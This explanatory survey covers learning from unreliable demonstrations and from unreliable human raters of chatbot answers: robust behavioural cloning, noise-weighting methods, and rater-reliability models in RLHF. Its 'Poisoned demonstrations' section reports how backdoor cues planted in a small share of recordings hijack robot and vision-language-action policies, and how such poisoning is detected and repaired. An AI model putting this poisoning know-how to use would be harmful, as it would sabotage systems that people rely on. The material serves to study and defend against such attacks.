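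When a task reward exists, it can set limits on style. *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (2025) trains a robot to imitate how a demonstrator moves while staying close to the best performance on the task. A weight that adjusts automatically during training balances the two aims. The method accepts any style compatible with near-best performance, but according to the paper, it does not distinguish useful features of a flawed demonstration from harmful ones. It also needs a task reward, which many users of imitation learning lack.

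For T-shirt folding, Allshire and colleagues kept only the later, more practised half of each person's recordings. Every operator stays in the data, so the rule cannot discard one person's style in favour of another's. The rule would not help with someone who was poor throughout, and some people's style may change as their skill does.

A user can also say which style they want. In *TacStyle* (2026), which covers wiping and folding, a language model chooses a style from a learned representation, given preference labels for only the two extremes. It can handle relative requests, such as folding more tightly than before. Policies that took the instruction directly did about as well only when they had labels for every style in the data. Preference labels record what someone wants, so they can be used to choose how tightly to fold, but not to judge whether an operator folds well.

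Whatever evidence a method uses, the final test can still hide a neglected style. *Physical AI* recommends measuring success separately for each strategy. Suppose a policy passes the obstacle on the left nine times out of ten, succeeding 95% of the time there but only 50% of the time on the right. Its overall success rate is 90.5%, which gives little hint of the weakness on the right. Training on more right-hand passes and testing again would show whether the strategy was at fault or the robot had too few examples of it.

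## Data that may be wrong or hostile: robust behavioural cloning

The methods so far estimate which demonstrators or recordings are good, and those estimates can be wrong. Robust statistics instead limits how much any small part of the data can change the result, without estimating anyone's skill. The limit applies whether that part comes from a clumsy operator, a broken sensor or someone hostile.

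*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to behavioural cloning. It starts with state-action pairs from one expert policy. An adversary then chooses a fraction ε of the pairs, with ε below one half, and changes them arbitrarily. The learner doesn't know which pairs changed. A method that withstands this ε-corruption also withstands accidental errors in the same share of the data.

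ILEED assumes that errors are random, and LEOS-IL assumes that everyone shares one bad policy. Liu and colleagues assume nothing about the bad pairs, but they assume all the others come from the same expert policy.

### The median of many small averages

Ordinary behavioural cloning picks the policy with the lowest average loss, where the loss on a state-action pair (s, a) is −log π(a|s). A single extreme value can shift an average by any amount. Suppose nine recordings of a bend show the steering wheel at 10 degrees and a faulty tenth shows 110. The average is 20 degrees, and if the faulty recording showed 1,010, the average would be 110. The median is 10 in both cases.

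The median-of-means estimator combines the mean and the median. It divides N values at random into M batches of size b, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages. Averaging smooths out ordinary variation, and taking the median keeps batches with extreme values from distorting the estimate.

This works only if most batches are clean. With 60,000 pairs and ε = 10%, 6,000 pairs are corrupted, and each can corrupt only one batch. Batches of three give 20,000 batches, so at least 70% are clean. The average is 0.9³ = 73%, because some corrupted pairs land in the same batch. The median then lies within the range of the clean averages, and the median batch is usually clean. With batches of seven, only 0.9⁷ = 48% would be clean on average, and the corrupted batches could determine the median.

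Liu and colleagues require b ≤ 1/(3ε), which keeps at least two thirds of the batches clean:

| Corrupted share ε | Largest batch allowed | Clean batches on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 74% |
| 10% | 3 | 73% |
| 20% | 1 | 80% |
| 33.3% | 1 | 67% |
| 40% | None | – |

Each batch needs at least one pair, so the rule works only up to ε = 1/3, although the definition of corruption allows any ε below one half.

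### A second policy for comparison

The simplest robust version of cloning would minimise the median of the batch losses. Liu and colleagues add a rival policy π′ and solve

min_π max_π′ median_j [ℓ_j(π) − ℓ_j(π′)]

where ℓ_j is the average loss on batch j. The rival looks for a policy that fits the middle batch better than π does, so π can only succeed by leaving no room for improvement. The rival is there mainly for the proof, and Liu and colleagues note that the simpler version can also be robust in practice. Subtracting the rival's loss may help in another way. A batch from an unpredictable part of the task raises both losses, so it doesn't look extreme.

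Their Algorithm 1 approximates the solution:

1. Start with two random policies, π and π′.
2. Divide the data at random into batches of size b.
3. Compute ℓ_j(π) − ℓ_j(π′) for every batch and find the batch with the median value.
4. Using that batch alone, adjust π to lower the difference and π′ to raise it.
5. Repeat from step 2, and return π at the end.

Raising the difference means lowering the rival's loss, so both policies learn to imitate the same batch. The rival affects only which batch they learn from. Because the objective is generally not convex, the algorithm may not find the true solution.

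### What the error bound promises

The main theorem bounds the squared distance between the learned policy's action probabilities and the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. The bound is a constant times the sum of two terms. The first is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, divided by N, as in ordinary cloning on clean data. The second is the value of the min-max objective at the end of training. According to Liu and colleagues, this value includes a part proportional to ε, which more data would not remove, and any shortfall from imperfect optimisation.

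A second theorem turns this into a bound on lost reward by taking the square root and multiplying by 1/(1 − γ)², a factor that accounts for compounding error. With γ = 0.99, that factor is 10,000. Leaving constants aside, 10% corruption would allow a loss of about 3,160 in a task where the total reward cannot exceed 100, so the bound offers no assurance about a particular robot.

The main theorem also seems to fail when the expert varies her actions. Suppose she passes an obstacle on the left 90% of the time and on the right 10%, and none of the data are corrupted. With batches of three, 73% of the batches contain only left passes, so the median batch does too, and both policies learn to pass on the left every time. The objective ends at zero, so the theorem implies that the learned policy approaches the expert's as the data grow, but it stays 10 percentage points away. The published proof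 treats the evidence in one small batch as if it were as strong as the evidence in the whole dataset.

An expert who always does the same thing in the same state would not cause this problem. But the example shows that a robust method discards a good style that supplies 10% of the data, just as it would discard 10% corruption.

### Tests with up to 20% corruption

Liu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots in PyBullet, with 60,000 pairs from a trained program. They changed the actions in up to 20% of the pairs to extreme or random values. The reward from ordinary cloning fell drastically, while robust cloning did nearly as well as cloning from clean data. At 15% corruption, ordinary cloning did not improve as the dataset grew from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs. Robust cloning took 134 seconds on Ant and 368 on Hopper to reach 95% of the expert's reward, compared with 49 and 88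 seconds for cloning from clean data.

The definition allows much worse corruption than these tests used. The corrupted pairs were chosen at random and their states stayed correct, so the learner still had mostly good examples of every situation. Real faults can be concentrated in one situation. If a sensor fails only in rain and 2% of the pairs come from rainy days, every example of driving in rain is wrong, although 98% of the dataset is clean. This would barely affect the theorem's guarantee, which averages over states, because rain makes up only 2% of them.

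### Methods that trust the most common behaviour

Other methods assume that good behaviour is more common than bad. Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, treat the demonstrator as an expert who occasionally makes mistakes. They first train a policy by ordinary behavioural cloning, then repeatedly retrain it. Each round weights every recorded action by the probability the previous policy gave it, so unlikely actions count for little.

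Suppose that the right action in some state has a share of 60% or 45% in the recordings, and the rest are all the same wrong action. Exact training would give the right action these probabilities:

| Share in the recordings | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 35% | 31% | 27% |

The method amplifies whichever action is most common. It can work even when most of the data are bad, provided the errors are scattered enough that the right action is still the most common one. In one experiment, Sasaki and Yamashina combined datasets in which 5% to 100% of the actions were random, so just over half of all the actions were random. Their method still matched the expert on three simulated robots, without ratings or any practice in the environment.

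Results were worse when the wrong action was always the same. Sasaki and Yamashina acknowledge that their method learns the bad behaviour if that behaviour forms the main peak in the data, which can happen if it is frequent or very consistent. Liu and colleagues add that the reweighting can discard correct but unusual examples. Their own method did better in their tests.

Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, assume that more than half of the data come from experts. Their method, RIL-Co, trains a classifier with a symmetric loss, meaning that the penalties for the two possible labels, ℓ(z) and ℓ(−z), always add up to the same constant c. If a share α of the labels is right, the average penalty is

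α·ℓ(z) + (1 − α)·ℓ(−z) = (2α − 1)·ℓ(z) + (1 − α)·c

For α = 0.7, this is 0.4 times the penalty for correct labels, plus a constant, so the best classifier is the same as with perfect labels. At α = 0.5, the multiplier is zero and the labels carry no information. Below 0.5, the multiplier is negative, which is label inversion again.

The classifier also needs examples of bad behaviour, which nobody has marked. RIL-Co uses co-training, in which two classifiers label data for each other so that neither learns only from its own mistakes. It worked in tests with up to 40% bad data, where VILD failed. RIL did far worse than LEOS-IL in Pan and colleagues' comparison, which used datasets where at most half of the pairs were good.

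### One demonstrator with half the data

Suppose one driver who always brakes late supplies half of the data, and several careful drivers supply the rest. Then ε = 50%, so robust cloning has no permissible batch size and RIL-Co's multiplier is zero.

Sasaki and Yamashina's method does worse than guessing, because the late braker is more consistent than the careful drivers. Suppose that in some state he always brakes late, while the careful drivers choose among three good actions. His action makes up half the pool, and the good ones make up 30%, 15% and 5%. After five rounds of exact training, the policy brakes late 93% of the time in that state.

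Such a large share is realistic, since robomimic's slowest operators supplied about two thirds of the steps in one mixture. A smaller share can also do harm if its errors are consistent. *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) studies datasets in which 30 of 130 recordings teach a plausible but wrong way of doing the task, which makes a real robot knock over the object. Its method aims to remove the influence of such recordings after training, once someone has identified them. The paper leaves out errors that average to zero, because ordinary retraining handles those better.

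None of the three robust methods uses the labels for who recorded each demonstration. If a learner treated each person's demonstrations as one batch and took the median across people, the late braker would count once, however much he recorded. But this would fail if one person recorded under several names. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) lists fake identities among the known threats to crowdsourcing.

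The alternative is to give the learner some trusted data, such as the small optimal set that Wang and colleagues use to clean the rest. They note that most methods need a certain proportion of optimal data, which may not be available.

### Poisoned demonstrations

Poisoning is deliberate corruption of training data. Its most worrying form is the backdoor, a fault that has no effect until a particular cue appears, so a poisoned robot policy can pass every ordinary test.

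Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, added a cue to about 2% of a simulated driving dataset. The cloned policy scored 839 points in normal driving, against 841 for a policy trained on clean data, but the cue could make it fail. They left the recorded actions unchanged, so methods that judge demonstrators by their actions would have had no basis for lowering anyone's estimated skill.

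In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) found the same weakness on a physical robot arm. They added three poisoned recordings to 320 clean ones. The arm's success rate stayed at about 50% without the cue but fell to zero with it. Poisoning caused only part of this drop, since the cue also lowered the unpoisoned policy's success rate to about 28%. They tested one robot on one task. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports a similar weakness at about 1% poisoning and covers four robot models that represent actions in different ways.

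These shares are far below the 10% or 20% that robust cloning tolerates in theory, but the theorem does not rule out a backdoor. It limits errors only in the states that the expert visits, where the cue may never appear. A policy could match the expert exactly in every ordinary state and still have the backdoor. Liu and colleagues did not test robust cloning against this kind of poisoning.

The percentage of poisoned data may also be a misleading measure of risk. Bühler and Schutera cite evidence that a roughly constant number of poisoned samples is enough to compromise language models across a wide range of sizes. If the same holds for robots, which they leave open, the percentage needed to cause harm falls as datasets grow.

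### Checking the data, the policy and the run

Defences can work before, during or after training. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) looks for recordings in which the written instruction doesn't match the movement. It treats each type of data as an independent expert and adjusts its weight, much as the Dawid–Skene model weights doctors' judgements. Cleaning the data this way helped robots follow instructions more than it improved their general control. The method assumes a fixed list of possible instructions.

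*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains policies with a computable lower bound on expected reward that holds despite a limited amount of poisoning. It distinguishes changes to single steps from changes to whole recordings, which are closer to what a hostile demonstrator would supply. The method is for offline reinforcement learning, so it needs data with rewards, which most demonstrations lack.

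Someone who already has a suspect policy can watch it run. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector that learns what a policy's internal activity looks like during clean runs and raises an alarm when the activity departs from that. The detector trains without examples of the cue. On tasks it had not seen, it caught 100%, 83% and 74% of activations for three kinds of poisoning, with false alarms in 0.6%, 8.6% and none of the clean runs. *TMT* also repaired poisoned policies by training them to act with the cue present as they did without it, which raised success with the cue present to between 92% and 96%. However, the repair uses observations that contain the cue, so someone has to discover the cue first.

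### Someone who behaves well until trusted

Skill estimates protect against crude sabotage. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, point out that the Dawid–Skene model gives little influence to a worker who always disagrees with the others. The protection fails against a worker who first gains a high reliability estimate. Tahmasebian and colleagues observe that reliability models offer some defence, but that a malicious worker can answer honestly on some tasks and mislead on others.

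In that case, the estimate makes matters worse. In the two-coin model, a person with an estimated accuracy of 95% gets a voting weight of 5.89, more than the combined weight of the observers with accuracies of 80% and 70% (4.46). A majority vote would have given that person one vote in three.

Methods for demonstrations have the same weakness. ILEED can give an unexpected action by a skilled person more weight than an expected one by an unskilled person. The problem can be worse in LEOS-IL, which scores a state-action pair by who tends to record it. If a trusted demonstrator is the only one who ever takes some strange action, the classifier correctly attributes it to that person, and LEOS-IL counts this as evidence that the action is optimal.

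Estimating skill from recent recordings would help when a demonstrator's quality changes. If someone makes 1,000 good recordings and then 50 bad ones, about 95% of their recordings are still good, but the last 50 are all bad. Recent recordings would help much less with someone who hides an occasional bad recording among good ones throughout.

Robust cloning gives no demonstrator extra weight for past good behaviour, so a saboteur gains nothing by earning trust first. It is weak in rare situations, where the only recordings may be a few bad ones. Bühler and Schutera recommend tracking where each dataset came from and auditing the recordings. They leave open how few poisoned recordings an auditor could still detect, and how that number changes as datasets become larger and more varied.

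## People who rate chatbot answers: annotator reliability in preference data

Several people can judge the same pair of chatbot answers, so the Dawid–Skene model suits chatbot ratings better than robot demonstrations. Developers can also test raters directly by asking them the same question twice or by checking their ratings against an answer key.

### From comparisons to a reward

Chatbot developers usually train on people's judgements by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe its three stages:

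1. Train a language model to imitate a curated set of good responses, which is a form of behavioural cloning.
2. Show raters two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a reward model that gives every answer a score.
3. Train the language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the stage 1 model.

The second stage relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

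P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r is an answer's score and σ is the sigmoid function from the ILEED model. If A's score is 1.39 higher than B's, raters should choose A 80% of the time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

The formula does not depend on who the rater is. Developers usually treat disagreement as noise around a fixed preference and expect the noise to average out with enough comparisons. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that three influential projects assumed a single rater even though raters and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

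Raters who choose at random do limited damage. If a quarter of the raters do so and the others choose answer A 80% of the time, A wins 72.5% of the comparisons. The estimated gap in scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.97, but A still scores higher. The damage is greater if careless raters handle one kind of question, such as long medical ones, because the language model is then rewarded less for answering those questions well.

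### Random raters and contrary raters

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added one number per rater to the Bradley–Terry model. In their version, Crowd-BT, η_k is the probability that rater k reports the true preference. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability that A is better, then

P(rater k chooses A) = η_k·p + (1 − η_k)·(1 − p)

With p = 0.8, a rater with η = 0.9 chooses A 74% of the time, one with η = 0.5 chooses it 50% of the time, and one with η = 0.1 chooses it 26% of the time. As in the two-coin model, the answers of the rater with η = 0.5 give no information. The rater with η = 0.1 may have misread the instructions, but their answers, once reversed, are as informative as those of the rater with η = 0.9.

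Crowd-BT is open to label inversion, since reversing every score and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves the likelihood unchanged. Chen and colleagues normally start the fitting with every η at 1, on the assumption that most raters are good. They tested this on 100 simulated raters who gave 4,000 answers about 100 items. The table shows the share of item pairs that each method put in the right order:

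| Average η | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, started at η = 1 | Crowd-BT, started from five known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.17 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

When most raters tended to pick the worse item, Crowd-BT ranked the items in nearly reverse order. Checking each rater on five comparisons with known answers was enough to correct the direction of the ranking.

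The gain was smaller with real people. Chen and colleagues asked 624 online workers which of two passages was harder to read, using 491 documents with known difficulty levels. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of the document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for plain Bradley–Terry and 67.0% for a version that first took a majority vote on each pair. There was little to correct because the workers were good at the task, and Crowd-BT estimated that about half of them were perfect.

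### RGPO: confusion matrices for chatbot raters

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, brought the Dawid–Skene model to chatbot training. Their method, RGPO (reliability-guided preference optimisation), treats each comparison as a case with three possible true answers: A is better, B is better, or they tie. Each rater has a three-by-three confusion matrix, so a rater who says "tie" to avoid committing has large entries in the tie column. RGPO then works as follows:

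1. Estimate the matrices and the probable true answers in turn, with the EM algorithm.
2. Give each comparison its most probable answer, and discard it if that answer is a tie.
3. Score each rater's reliability, q, as the average of the three probabilities of answering correctly (the diagonal of the matrix).
4. Add up the q of the raters who chose A and of those who chose B, ignoring ties, and convert the totals into shares P_A and P_B.
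5. Compute the agreement s = 1 − H, where H is the entropy of the two shares in bits. A unanimous vote gives s = 1 and an even split gives s = 0.
6. Multiply the comparison's training loss by ½·(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ is a constant that Huang and colleagues set to 1.

The last formula produces these weights for four raters:

| Votes | Agreement s | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 1.00 | 0.88 |
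| Three (q = 0.8) against one (q = 0.5) | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Three (q = 0.5) against one (q = 0.8) | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Two against two, equal q | 0.00 | 0.50 |

An evenly split comparison therefore keeps more than half the influence of a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues call the weight on contentious comparisons minimal, but the formula as written lowers it only moderately.

The reliability score also rewards raters for sometimes answering "tie", which has little to do with care. A rater who never answers "tie" has a zero in one of the three diagonal positions, so q cannot exceed 0.67 even if every other answer is right. The average score on one of the two datasets was 0.65. The method also treats contrary raters inconsistently, because step 1 reverses their votes while step 4 counts them at face value, though with little weight.

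Huang and colleagues also say that the scores do not penalise raters who happened to get ambiguous comparisons. But the Dawid–Skene model has no term for difficulty. On an ambiguous comparison, the model spreads the probability over several possible answers, so whatever a rater says counts partly as a mistake.

### What RGPO improved

The first dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons with four ratings each, from 227 people. The second, from HelpSteer2, has 11,824 comparisons but doesn't identify the raters, so Huang and colleagues grouped ratings by their position in the record, treating every third rating listed, for example, as the same person's. The six positions got reliability scores from 0.48 to 0.70. Different people may have filled the same position, so these scores can't be read as any individual's skill.

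They trained two small open models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, a language model judges whether the trained model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4. The win rates below, in percent, include a correction for the judge's preference for long answers:

| Data and method | Llama, plain | Llama, RGPO | Qwen, plain | Qwen, RGPO |
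|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3 | – | 49.1 | – |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 52.0 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 | 63.3 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 | 42.9 | 54.6 | 55.8 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 | 31.8 | 44.3 | 46.4 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 | 40.3 | 31.0 | 38.5 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 | 38.8 | 47.6 | 48.2 |

RGPO helped in every row, though often by only a point or two. On Arena-Hard, a second benchmark with harder questions, it slightly lowered two of Qwen's scores. In the HelpSteer2 rows, every version of Qwen that trained on those comparisons did worse than the untrained one. RGPO reduced the harm, but leaving the data out would have worked better.

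Most of the gain seems to come from discarding and relabelling comparisons. For Llama with DPO on MultiPref, estimation without weighting reached 37.5%, while weighting without estimation reached 35.8%, barely better than plain DPO. The estimation step classified 29% of MultiPref's comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when every vote counted equally, so RGPO trained on about a fifth fewer comparisons. This reduction also explains why each pass through the data took 19% less time, which Huang and colleagues present as a benefit of cleaner training data.

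The estimated skills may matter less than the removal of close calls. Huang and colleagues tested an alternative filter that removed answers whose raters said they were unsure or guessing. It reached only 36.1%, but it removed just 4% of the individual answers. A fairer test would discard the comparisons with the closest votes, without estimating anyone's reliability, until the same number remained.

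### One true preference

RGPO assumes that every comparison has a latent true preference. Huang and colleagues say this is a statistical device for combining conflicting ratings and need not mean that one answer is objectively correct. However, the calculation lowers a rater's estimated reliability for departing from the inferred preference, whatever the reason.

RGPO's own examples show that picking a single winner is harmless for some comparisons but not for others. All four raters preferred the same explanation of a Sierpinski triangle, a well-defined mathematical figure. But two raters preferred each of two lists of ways to keep food warm. Five listed raters also split over two versions of a fictional scene about two feuding kingdoms, with two preferring each version and one calling it a tie. RGPO picked a winner in both cases. It gave these comparisons low weights, but it still slightly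 lowered its reliability estimates for raters on the losing side because they had a different taste in lists or fiction.

### Less precise raters can be worth asking

In the Boltzmann model, a rater with precision β chooses A over B with probability σ(β·(r_A − r_B)), so mistakes are common when two answers are nearly equal and rare when one is much better. Crowd-BT's η, by contrast, applies equally to easy and hard comparisons.

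*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) showed that the most precise rater isn't always the best to ask. A perfect rater chooses A every time, whether A is slightly better or much better. A rater with precision β = 1 chooses A 62% of the time if the reward gap is 0.5 and 88% of the time if it is 2, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the gap. The paper simulated 21 raters with precisions from 0 to 4 who compared restaurants. The best strategy asked precise raters first, to learn which features were desirable, and less precise ones later, to learn how much each feature mattered. It did better than always asking the most precise rater.

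This works only if how often raters make mistakes depends on the gap in quality between the answers. A rater who errs because she is tired or clicking quickly may err just as often when one answer is far better as when the two are close, and then her mistakes can't be used to estimate the gap. Barnett and colleagues also assumed that the learner knows each rater's precision.

Freedman and colleagues showed how to estimate raters' precision up to a common scale. If two raters judge the same pair many times, and one picks the better answer 73% of the time and the other 95%, their log-odds are about 1 and 3. The second rater is about three times as precise, but their actual precisions remain unknown, as in ILEED. The raters must judge the same pair, since otherwise one may have had easier questions.

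Active teacher selection decides at each step whether to act on what it knows or pay to ask someone, and whom to ask. In one simulation, a program recommended conferences to a student and could consult three professors, one of whom answered at random. The program earned more reward when it chose which professor to ask than when the professor was picked at random, in which case it typically failed to find the best conference. In another simulation, Covid tests with different prices took the place of raters, and only active teacher selection both found the best vaccine and kept testing costs low.

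These problems were small enough for the program to track its uncertainty about every possible reward, which nobody can do for a chatbot. Freedman and colleagues also warn that precision estimates may be biased against some educational or cultural groups, so a program that selects raters with high estimated precision may stop asking those groups.

Crowd-BT can also choose which rater to ask, but it has to estimate how reliable the raters are at the same time. When Chen and colleagues gave no extra weight to learning about raters, accuracy rose quickly and then fell, because the program kept sending questions to bad raters it had never checked. When they gave it too much weight, the program learned little about the items at first.

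### Hiring raters who agree with the developers

Developers can also deal with unreliability before collecting any data. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes two opposite policies from 2022. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI measured how often applicants agreed with its researchers and generally turned away those who agreed less than 75% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with a chatbot, banned a few for very poor work, and did not filter by agreement. It hoped that a larger, more varied dataset would make up for the lack of checking.

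A 75% agreement threshold can admit careless people and reject careful ones. An applicant who shares all the researchers' views but answers 40% of the questions by tossing a coin would agree with them 60% + 20% = 80% of the time on average, and would usually pass. An applicant who reads everything closely but sincerely disagrees on 30% of the questions would agree only 70% of the time and fail.

Whether that is a mistake depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time for, in which case agreement with the developers is the right test. They may provide evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true or how the public would react to it. Or they may have authority to decide, as a representative sample of the population. Testing raters for agreement with the developers or with each other defeats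 the purpose of a representative sample.

Coyne argues that many instructions leave the rater's role unclear. InstructGPT's raters had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but were not told whose idea of helpful or harmless to apply. Some of the disagreement in preference data may come from raters who interpreted the task differently.

### When taste costs a rater her vote

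Suppose 60% of raters prefer short answers, 40% prefer detailed ones, and each rater picks the kind she prefers 95% of the time. The short answer then wins 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59% of comparisons. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons gives a reward gap of 0.36, as if everyone slightly preferred short answers, although every rater has a strong preference one way or the other.

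Adding a reliability parameter η for each rater makes this worse. Crowd-BT can fit the same data by giving the short answer a much higher score, the majority an η of 0.95 and the minority an η of 0.05. It then reverses the minority's answers, counting their votes for more detail as votes for the short answer.

Now suppose that half of the comparisons are about length and the other half are about accuracy, on which every rater chooses the right answer 95% of the time. A minority rater matches the majority's view on 95% of the accuracy questions and 5% of the length questions, which averages to η = 0.5. Crowd-BT therefore gives no weight to any of her answers, including the ones about accuracy. Treating everyone as reliable and length as nearly a toss-up fits worse, with an average log-likelihood per answer of −0.44 against −0.40. RGPO can make the same mistake because its confusion matrices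 do not record what a comparison was about. Skill estimates for robot operators can go wrong in the same way when their styles differ.

Some models allow raters to want different things. Freedman and colleagues, whose own method assumes that all raters want the same thing, cite *Diverging Preferences* (2024), by Michael Zhang and others, as modeling disagreement over values. They also cite work by Siththaranjan and others on hidden context, meaning influences on a rater's choice that the data do not record, such as taste. That work models the raters as a distribution rather than as individuals, so it can represent a divided population but cannot identify a particular rater to consult. Freedman and colleagues also cite a proof that no single Boltzmann rater can reproduce the choices of a mixed group.

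### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question these models' shared assumption that a rater who answers has a preference to report. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people give opinions on subjects they have never thought about, and that these opinions change when people are asked again. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

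Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets of ratings on a numerical scale. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors in doing the task and one as a real but unsettled opinion. These figures cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

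The second dataset, PluriHarms, records how harmful people found various requests. Some requests were rewordings of others, and 16.7% of the paired ratings for these differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a rephrased version at 0.

Inconsistent raters also gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency, but a ceiling effect could explain part of this, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering by consistency would then favour severe raters without making the data more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

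Consistent ratings may still reflect raters' working conditions more than the answers being compared. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters who spend long periods under stress, for example reading distressing material, may come to prefer different responses, such as ones that offer immediate emotional validation. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift together. Averaging their ratings would not remove this shared shift, which might even make the raters look more reliable by increasing their agreement. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but no results yet.

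### Telling a careless rater from a dissenting one

Asking the two applicants to the 75% test the same clear-cut questions again some weeks later can tell them apart, which comparing their answers with other people's cannot. The careful dissenter gives the same answer every time. The careless applicant gives her real view 80% of the time, so her two answers match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. With 50 repeated questions, the careful dissenter would have 50 matches and the careless applicant about 34, a difference too large to be luck.

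Ghafouri and colleagues recommend four tests of this kind. The table adds a check against known answers, like the one Chen and colleagues used:

| Test | Careless rater | Careful dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question later | Answers often change | Answers stay the same |
| Reword the question | Answers often change | Answers stay the same |
| Swap the order of the two answers | Choice may follow the position | Choice follows the answer |
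| Ask several questions about one value | No clear pattern | A consistent position |
| Ask questions with a known answer | Many mistakes | Few mistakes |

The repeated questions should not be close calls, because careful raters also change their minds when their preference is weak. The questions with known answers should concern facts or obvious failures, such as a chatbot that only repeats the prompt, because questions about tone or politics test agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. A rater who misread the instructions and consistently picks the worse answer would fail only the questions with known answers.

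None of the consistency tests catches a rater who interprets the question differently from other raters. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each may apply that meaning consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they read the criteria, or testing statistically whether the same question works differently in different groups of raters. To detect changes caused by working conditions, developers could repeat questions at the start and end of a work shift and measure the average change across raters.

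All of these tests require knowing who gave each answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that available datasets don't reliably include rater identities, and HelpSteer2 is an example. Repeating questions also costs money and adds no new comparisons, though Ghafouri and colleagues think even a small set of repeats would be useful.

Once the tests have identified a careful dissenter, the developers still have to decide how to use her votes. Coyne recommends splitting the judgement into separate dimensions and choosing the raters' role for each. In the earlier example, raters would judge accuracy and length separately. Crowd-BT would then estimate that the minority is right about accuracy 95% of the time, and their answers on accuracy would count in full. No rater is wrong about length, so there would be no reason to estimate reliability there. Developers could keep the 60–40 split on length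 or use jury learning, which models each rater and lets developers choose which groups decide and in what proportions.
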